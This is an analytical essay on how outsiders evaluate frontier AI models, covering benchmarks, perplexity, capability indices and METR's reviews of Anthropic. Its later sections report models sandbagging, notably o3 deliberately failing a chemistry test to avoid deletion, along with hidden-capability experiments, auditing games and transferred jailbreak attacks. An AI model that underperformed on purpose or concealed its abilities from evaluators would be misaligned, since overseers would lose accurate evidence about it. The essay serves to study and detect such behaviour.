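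GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were all clearly strong models in 2025, but their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, can't rank them. Their developers reported 85.7%, 86.4% and 87.5%. The highest and lowest scores differ by fewer than four questions, and each score has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.

Some benchmarks change to avoid this problem. Terminal-Bench 4.0 drops tasks that have become too easy, repairs others and sets time and memory limits using Anthropic's method. As a result, scores on the new version can't be compared directly with scores on the old one.

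A benchmark's highest achievable score can also be well below 100% without anyone knowing it. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of FrontierMath's problems contained errors. In October 2025, allowing for errors in 10%, it concluded that about a fifth of the benchmark was probably out of reach for the models of the day. Across all their runs, the models it had tested had together solved 57% of the main problems. In June 2026 it released a corrected version, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

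Epoch AI gives an error rate of 43% for the main part of the old version and now rescales the scores as if the maximum had been 57%. Together, the models had also solved 57% of the problems. The exact match may be a coincidence, since not every error makes a problem unsolvable, but errors in the benchmark could explain why no model had solved the rest. Rescaling raises GPT-5.4 Pro's score from 50% to 88%, so the original score would have badly misled a reader who took it as evidence of what the model couldn't do.

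### How far public methods can fix this

Keeping questions private stops them from entering the training data through the public web. It did not prevent errors in FrontierMath, and probably made them harder to find, because outsiders could not inspect most of the problems. Testing a model on the developer's own servers also reveals the questions to the developer. Epoch AI notes that evaluators may avoid those servers for private benchmarks, even though they are the natural reference for the model's performance. Testers can still keep the answers to a held-out set secret, because the developer never needs to see them.

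Fresh tasks, such as the unsolved Erdős problems, provide stronger evidence because no model can have memorised their answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems also avoids the earlier trouble over privileged access, because the group promises to offer everyone its answer-checking programs on the same terms. But such tasks are expensive to write, and each solved problem leaves one fewer for the next test. They also aren't always as fresh as their writers believe. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that had defeated every earlier model, apparently by finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that cut out much of the work.

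When evaluators disclose scaffolds, budgets and attempts in enough detail, readers can tell whether two scores are comparable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which covers the group's own runs of the coding benchmark, lists the tools, the token limits and the 16 tasks excluded because they don't run reliably. It also describes how the group blocks internet access and deletes each project's later history so that models can't look up the fix. When a better scaffold and higher limits raised scores in February 2026, the group recorded the change and re-tested key models. But disclosure doesn't improve the tasks themselves, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A developer can also disclose every setting of the run it publishes without mentioning the other nine variants.

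Using the same scaffold for all models makes the comparison fairer. The maintainers of SWE-bench did this in February 2026, and Willison (2026) welcomed the results in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* because the models' developers hadn't produced them. But a shared scaffold may still suit one model better than another, and a simple one may understate what all of them can do.

The strongest evidence for published scores comes from independent reruns. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond results with the published figures for eight models, each from a different developer, and found no statistically significant differences. One published figure came from an outside tester endorsed by the developer. The other seven averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, which is within the range of chance. The largest gap among them was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which belongs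 to the model family involved in the Arena controversy. The developers appear to have reported their scores accurately on this test.

A rerun through a public interface can therefore catch an invented score, an undisclosed advantage in the set-up or a lucky run. It can't remove contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will reproduce them for the second tester too. A variant that the developer chose because it happened to suit these questions will also keep its advantage until someone writes new ones. Charnock and colleagues add that, in tests of commercial models, safeguards can hide what a model can do and query caps can prevent testers from collecting enough data. Before release, outsiders can query a model only if the developer gives them access.

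## Can published figures stand in for tests of unreleased models?

Companies use their strongest models internally before they release them. A chart Anthropic published on 4 December 2026 ends with three internal models, from August, September and November, that customers still could not use. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, the November model is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

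Few outsiders have tested unreleased models. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI, reports in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a study of catastrophic risk. Outsiders without such access have to work from the figures companies choose to publish, or make estimates without them.

### Perplexity

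A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Perplexity measures how well those probabilities fit a text that the model did not train on. For a text of N tokens, *Understanding perplexity in language model evaluation* gives the formula

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln P(token i, given the tokens before it) ).

The expression in the brackets is the model's average loss, or log-perplexity. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1 as each one came up. Their product is 0.01, so the loss is −ln(0.01)/4 ≈ 1.15 and the perplexity is about 3.2. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

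On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5, including one it had not released. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) he acknowledges that publishing the numbers gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of them: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last model. Because the gains multiply across tokens, the last model would then give an average 100-token passage about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 gave it.

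Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based partly on perplexity. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Perplexity has some advantages here because it needs no grading software or scaffold, and it can keep falling after benchmark scores can rise no further. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool. Loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

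It is less clear what a given log-perplexity means for a model's abilities. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a value of 0.68 to 0.70. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which value.

The average loss per token also depends on how the software cuts text into tokens. Suppose a model's losses over a passage add up to 200. If the passage has 200 tokens, the average is 1.0. If the software cuts the same passage into 250 shorter tokens and the total stays the same, the average falls to 0.8, although the model predicts the text no better. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* warns against comparisons across vocabularies for this reason. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the problem. Mowshowitz mentions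 a concern that OpenAI's graph doesn't correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o.

The measured loss also depends on the choice of text. If the text also appeared in the training data, the loss would look too low, and OpenAI concedes that it had only a small amount of text from outside that data. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

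To check a point on the curve, an outsider would need the test text and the probability that the pretrained model gave to each token in it. This would take only grey-box access, but nobody outside OpenAI can query that checkpoint.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Another approach combines the scores from many benchmarks into one number. In "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (December 2025), Ho and colleagues borrow a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score is

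1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))).

A program then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. For example, on a benchmark with D = 140 and a = 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 should score 27% and a model with an ability of 150 should score 73%. On a harder benchmark with D = 160 and the same slope, the same two models should score 5% and 27%. A third model that took only the harder benchmark and scored 27% would also get an ability of 150.

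Epoch AI used the method to build its Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on that index grew almost twice as fast in one two-year period as in the two years before it, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Anthropic's own version, the AECI, adds internal benchmarks to the external ones, so its numbers are not comparable with the public index.

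Both versions carry over the faults of the benchmarks they use and lose precision as those benchmarks saturate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, even for public models. A single number also can't show that a model is strong in mathematics but weak at logic puzzles, as Olmo was compared with Qwen.

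An index can still show progress that perplexity does not show. The table gives figures from Kaplan's article, as reported in a Japanese news item, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | AECI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the best perplexity, but o1 and o3 both score higher on the index. Those two learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and doesn't change this measure of perplexity. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet have nearly equal losses but index scores of 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz points out that the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Perplexity alone would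 therefore have missed most of the progress in that period.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast models improve when perplexity stays the same. He needed no company's help because he used models with public weights. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at best halve the speed of progress.

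Kaplan also objects that companies could shift the capped number by changing the training recipe or the test format, and that a cap would give them a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. He proposes tracking general capability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

For an unreleased model, however, the scores that go into an index come from the developer. In its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, for example, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores from Anthropic on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. Chance errors largely cancel out across 212 scores, but an error common to all of them, such as weak elicitation, would not, and an evaluator can't find it by looking at the scores.

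### Estimates of training compute

Outsiders can also estimate how much computing a company spent on training, and sometimes they need no help from the company to do it. One common method multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens and then by six, because training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For Olmo 3 this gives

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.7 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

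The other method starts from the hardware. Olmo's 1,024 chips ran for 56 days. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and training used 40% of that capacity, the total is about 2.0 × 10²⁴ operations. This is almost twice the first estimate, partly because it includes the later stages of training. The two methods differ this much even for a model whose developers published everything. For a closed model, outsiders have to guess the inputs from clues such as the company's total supply of chips.

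Those guesses seem to have been poor in Anthropic's case. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. A LessWrong forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan's claim covers only "most" of them. Anthropic hasn't given a figure for each model, so nobody outside the company can check its correction.

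Even an accurate estimate of training compute would be a weak guide to a model's ability, because training methods keep improving. Ho and colleagues estimate that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations today would match one trained with 3.6 × 10²⁷ two years ago. An outsider who overestimates the compute behind a strong model will also underestimate how efficient its developer has become, and therefore what the developer could do with a larger run.

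### Figures on research speed-up

If AI is speeding up AI research, the next model may arrive sooner than past trends suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on this, most of which measure activity. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* reported that by mid-August the company's research staff were running 3.1 workdays of agent time for each workday of human labour. OpenAI cautions that such numbers are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because the tasks that agents can't do will become the bottleneck.

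Success rates are closer to what outsiders want to know. OpenAI had an AI agent review researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person and judge whether the task had succeeded. The analysis left out sessions with an unclear outcome. In November, OpenAI published new figures using an updated method in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). For tasks of two to four hours, agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

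OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, and that alone could produce a rise of this size. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of the easy tasks in a band and 10% of the hard ones. If a fifth of the tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 24%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and start choosing easy tasks half the time, the rate rises to 45% with no improvement in the agents. I doubt this explains the whole increase, but only someone who can read the sessions could find out how much of it is due to better agents.

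Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This would mean eight times as much research only if each line were as useful as before and research still needed the same proportion of code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumes equal quality and length and concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic has also cited a staff survey that suggested a fourfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that Anthropic didn't tell readers what the survey question was or how long people spent answering it.

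In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes regularly measuring the share of AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. It plans to have outside evaluators verify the measurements. METR has already examined Anthropic's claims in this area twice, with a different amount of access each time.

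### METR's review of a risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed that argument in May, with access to the report, additional non-public material from Anthropic and some information from an earlier review. It asked whether the evidence was adequate and the reasoning sound, and what Anthropic could do to reduce the risk.

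METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Much of the criticism concerned a survey of Anthropic staff about their use of the model. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Apart from the survey, the report's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

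METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. Outsiders have no such public evidence for an unreleased model, so they may have only a weak argument from the developer.

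METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey. The review could not make this evidence public. METR had seen some of it through other work with the company, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out of the report.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

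METR's second examination went much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's fuller list of the data, which includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens.

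METR's central calculation found that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

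METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence on the cause.

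Inside access changed what METR could conclude. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. Mowshowitz adds that including more internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. According to the article, Anthropic nevertheless thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

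The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Readers can check only part of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator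 with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising redactions, and that one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Some of what METR saw may since have become public. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who suspects that the unredacted assessment contained Anthropic's perplexity scores. A month after the assessment, Kaplan published the company's loss curve. How Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety is still unchecked. METR had planned to examine this split, but Anthropic dropped that part of the work midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

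## What does access to the weights add?

METR spent most of its eleven weeks at Anthropic on interviews and studying internal data. An outsider can also investigate a model directly, by reading its activations, altering its weights or training it further. This matters most for claims that a model can't do something, because a model that fails when prompted may still have the ability.

### The argument for white-box access

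Casper and colleagues argue that without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a model will never do something, because there are too many possible prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token prompts, far more than the number of particles in the known universe.

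White-box access makes the search for revealing prompts more efficient. An auditor who can compute gradients can estimate which change to a prompt would make a given answer more likely, instead of trying changes blindly. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box methods as roundabout versions of this. Some estimate the gradient from a large number of queries. Others use the gradients of a model with public weights to find a prompt, then try it on the closed model. This second method produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, so an outsider can get some of the benefit of gradients without access to the closed model's internals.

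Looking inside a model might also provide evidence that it can't do something. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. Test conversations can only supply examples, but if no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was liberal or conservative, the model would have no basis for treating the two differently. The logic is sound, but the test will rarely rule out pandering, because a capable model that has just read "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact somewhere.

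The third argument for access to the weights is that it lets an auditor fine-tune the model, or train it further, to look for dormant abilities. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and sometimes to forget dangerous knowledge, but fine-tuning on a small number of examples can often undo this.

Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques but did not measure how much each improves an audit. Other researchers have since tested several of them, with mixed results.

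### Why a model might hide what it can do

Fine-tuning and activations matter partly because models don't always do their best. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test. A hidden note stated that high-scoring models would be deleted. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that o3 worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. The score alone would have suggested that o3 was bad at chemistry.

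A model that sandbags only on tests has to recognise them, and recent models usually can. O'Brien reports that in AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but revealed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Anthropic checked the activations of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, for unspoken awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives the rates as 6.5% for unspoken awareness and 0.8% for stated awareness.

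A model that recognises a test may still try its hardest, so Apollo Research and OpenAI edited o3's written reasoning to find out whether awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment measured o3's behaviour rather than its capabilities, but it shows that awareness can change what a tester sees. An ordinary customer couldn't run it, because the standard interface doesn't allow edits to the reasoning.

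Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Unlocking an ability with one example

To test whether auditors can recover a hidden ability, researchers need a model known to have one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models by fine-tuning a strong model on two sets of answers. The model learned to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model, mistakes included, when it didn't. For programming, they trained a model with 7 billion weights to imitate one with 1 billion. They used the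 password to confirm that the model still had the ability, then tried to bring it out without the password.

Their main method was to fine-tune the locked model on demonstrations, which are correct answers from another source such as GPT-4. Each training step adjusts the weights to make the demonstrated answer more likely. On tasks with long answers, including programming and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One worked answer can't teach a model to program, so if it greatly raises scores on other problems, most of the ability must already have been in the weights.

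Unlocking performance on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because one letter carries much less information than a page of code. Unlocking one skill also tended to unlock others. For example, training on one area of mathematics recovered the others, even when each area had its own password. Poor demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, worked less well, leaving the locked model better than Llama but often far below its own hidden level.

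Auditors may have no good demonstrations, especially if the model is better at the task than any available expert. With reinforcement learning, they only need to recognise a good answer. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 answers and repeated this 50 times. The method recovered most of the programming ability. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model solved so few problems that there was little to reward.

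A model that sandbags thoroughly could leave the training with no successes to build on. If it succeeds on average once in a million attempts, there is a 97% chance that all 32,000 attempts will fail.

The models were fairly small, and Greenblatt and colleagues had added the lock by fine-tuning, which may make it easier to remove. In a toy experiment with models locked from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data. The researchers also did not try to protect the lock against further training, though a developer trying to fool an auditor might.

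### Recovering knowledge that a developer tried to remove

Che and colleagues tried fine-tuning on a problem closer to what auditors face. Some developers use "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. The team made or collected 65 versions of Llama 3 8B in which one of eight unlearning methods had suppressed biology knowledge that could be misused. They attacked each version in eleven ways. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six, which they call model tampering, changed the activations or the weights.

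The table shows scores on a multiple-choice biology test for the original model and for the best version from four of the eight methods.

| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
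| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Random guessing would score about 25%. An auditor limited to prompts could easily conclude that representation rerouting had erased the knowledge, when nearly all of it was still there. TAR resisted tampering best, but it also made the model worse at writing fluent text.

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. The examples came from biology papers, so the models may have learned a little from them, but it is hard to believe they learned that much in one step.

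The better of two fine-tuning attacks equalled or beat all five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then contributed a private prompt attack that most of the team couldn't access, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. The exceptions matter for claims that a model lacks a capability, because a clever prompt can still work on a model when fine-tuning has failed. The score after fine-tuning is therefore a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve, but not a strict upper limit.

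Testing a model after modifying its weights can also overstate the risk it poses. If customers can only send prompts, they may be unable to use an ability that appears only after fine-tuning. If the weights are public or stolen, the score after modification is the relevant one.

Two of the five prompt attacks used gradients, which require access to the weights, so the experiment compares changing the prompt with changing the model rather than black-box with white-box access. It also covers only one small base model.

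### Auditors who don't know the answer

Greenblatt and Che knew that something was hidden in their models. A real auditor has to find out whether anything is hidden, and must also avoid false alarms. Auditing games simulate this by having one team prepare a model and another investigate it. In Anthropic's 2025 game, the investigators looked for a hidden objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that a team with access to the weights and the training data found it, while a team that could only query the model through an interface did not.

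This is direct evidence that deeper access can determine whether an audit succeeds. But the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the weights alone contributed. The team was also looking for a goal, which is a different task from measuring a capability.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes AISI's game, in which a red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team had to work out which models were underperforming and on what tasks. The red team gave some of the models odd habits to mislead the blue team.

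| Model | What the red team did | Sandbagging? |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained a 70-billion-weight model to imitate an 8-billion one on most tasks unless it saw a password | Yes |
| Oak | Trained the same large model to underperform only on hacking challenges, and to overuse double negatives | Yes |
| Baobab | Trained a model to overuse double negatives and repeat multiple-choice options | No |
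| Maple | Trained a model to switch languages now and then while reasoning | No |
| Yew | Padded the 8-billion-weight model with layers that do nothing | No |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and the raw weights of all five models. It could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but the rules forbade training. It classified one model correctly, while coin flips would have got 2.5 right on average. It accused all three honest models and declared only Cedar, one of the two dishonest models, fit for release.

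The transcripts misled the team. Cedar had learned to match the small model's probabilities for every possible next token, so its mistakes looked like those of a model doing its best. Yew's mistakes really were those of a small model, but the team expected more from a model that appeared much larger. An AI agent that reviewed the transcripts from Baobab found Baobab's score of 49.9% suspicious because it was so close to 50%.

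Prompts didn't help much either. The team tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for unusual jumps in performance, but some honest models gained more than Cedar did.

The activations contained better evidence. The blue team told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, gave it statements to continue from and recorded its activations. It then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that separated the two cases, and applied it to the activations from the capability tests. Cedar scored high for deception across many tests, more consistently than any other model. But double negatives also set off the probes on Baobab and Oak, and the team had no reliable way to correct for this, so it didn't trust the probes enough to act on them.

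In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It fine-tuned them repeatedly on a single correct answer written by Claude. Cedar's scores rose sharply, beyond the level that the password unlocked. The team correctly identified Cedar as a sandbagger and cleared Maple, but it now wrongly cleared Oak, which left it with two correct verdicts out of five.

The team had run out of time to train Oak on a hacking challenge. When Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards, training on a single demonstration raised Oak's score by 35 points. The password raised it by only 13, so much of the 35-point gain can't have come from removing the sandbagging. Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and most of the models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, where the opponent always made the same replies and a model could win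 by copying the demonstration move for move.

False alarms like these are a serious problem for an auditor checking whether a model is deceiving its testers, but they matter less to one measuring what the model can do. Except in cases like tic-tac-toe, where the training gave away the answer, a higher score is useful whether the model had been sandbagging or the first tester had used a poor prompt. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training to remove possible sandbagging without first trying to detect it.

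The method depends on having a correct demonstration of the same kind of task. Training Oak on other subjects barely improved its hacking, although training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points. A developer or model that hides only one dangerous skill could therefore pass the audit unless the auditor trains the model on that skill. Good demonstrations may not exist for open-ended research.

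Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests also failed to raise any score noticeably. It cut refusals almost to zero, but most scores fell. A helpful-only model, which developers often prepare for dangerous-capability tests, can therefore still be sandbagging.

After the game, the researchers tried adding random noise to the weights. The noise is meant to disrupt whatever is suppressing a model's performance before it damages the ability itself, so that a sandbagging model improves while one that isn't sandbagging gets worse. The best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the original on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 times on tasks where they weren't. Both gains were probably partly luck, since the researchers took the highest score from several noise levels. Models that had merely been told to underperform typically doubled their scores, so noise may work better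 against crude sandbagging.

The game involved one blue team and a handful of models, too few to estimate how often any method would succeed. It was also unrealistic in ways that could make the methods look better or worse than they are. The red team trained the models to underperform automatically, whereas a real model might have to reason about underperforming and leave traces. A real model might also perform well whenever it recognises training and keep sandbagging elsewhere. The rules also prohibited the red team from training its models against the probes, which a dishonest developer could do.

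### The limits of looking inside

A full understanding of how a model works would give auditors much stronger evidence than a probe that reacts to double negatives. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working towards that understanding. Lindsey, a member of the team, announced in December 2026 that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months, because fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Work on tools that translate activations into text is going better, and Anthropic uses these tools in its monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

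Lindsey thinks interpretability is becoming more necessary because outputs and written reasoning may reveal less about what a model is doing. Auditors can use activations to find leads, but nobody can yet prove that a large model lacks a capability by inspecting its weights.

### How much access, and what can replace it?

Even useful access may not be worth granting if more queries would work as well. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied each network's access to the audited model, the number of queries and the network's size, which stood for computing power. They drew curves connecting the combinations that gave equally good results. Where a curve slopes, an auditor can make up for less access with more queries or computing power, but where it runs parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't improve the audit.

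None of the three tasks in the study is a capability test. The study also did not measure the benefits of fine-tuning, because the deepest access it covered was to activations.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps. For all but the smallest probes, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor mainly needs to see enough of them.

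In the second task, a dishonest developer received a query but returned the model's response to a different input. The probe had to distinguish these responses from honest ones. Goyal and colleagues measured its success by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen dishonest response higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. If a probe scores two dishonest responses at 0.9 and 0.6 and two honest ones at 0.7 and 0.2, the dishonest response scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

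A probe given only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average. A neural network computes its answer in a series of layers, and access to the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle hidden layer added almost nothing, but the first, which is closest to the input, added 0.05. Larger probes rarely helped, and queries beyond about 100 per model helped little. Access was decisive here because the developer had chosen a false response that looked plausible from outside.

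The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The models labelled statements as true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive, and the probe had to detect the lies. The table shows the average AUROC for different amounts of access and data.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text and output probabilities | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
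| The same, plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

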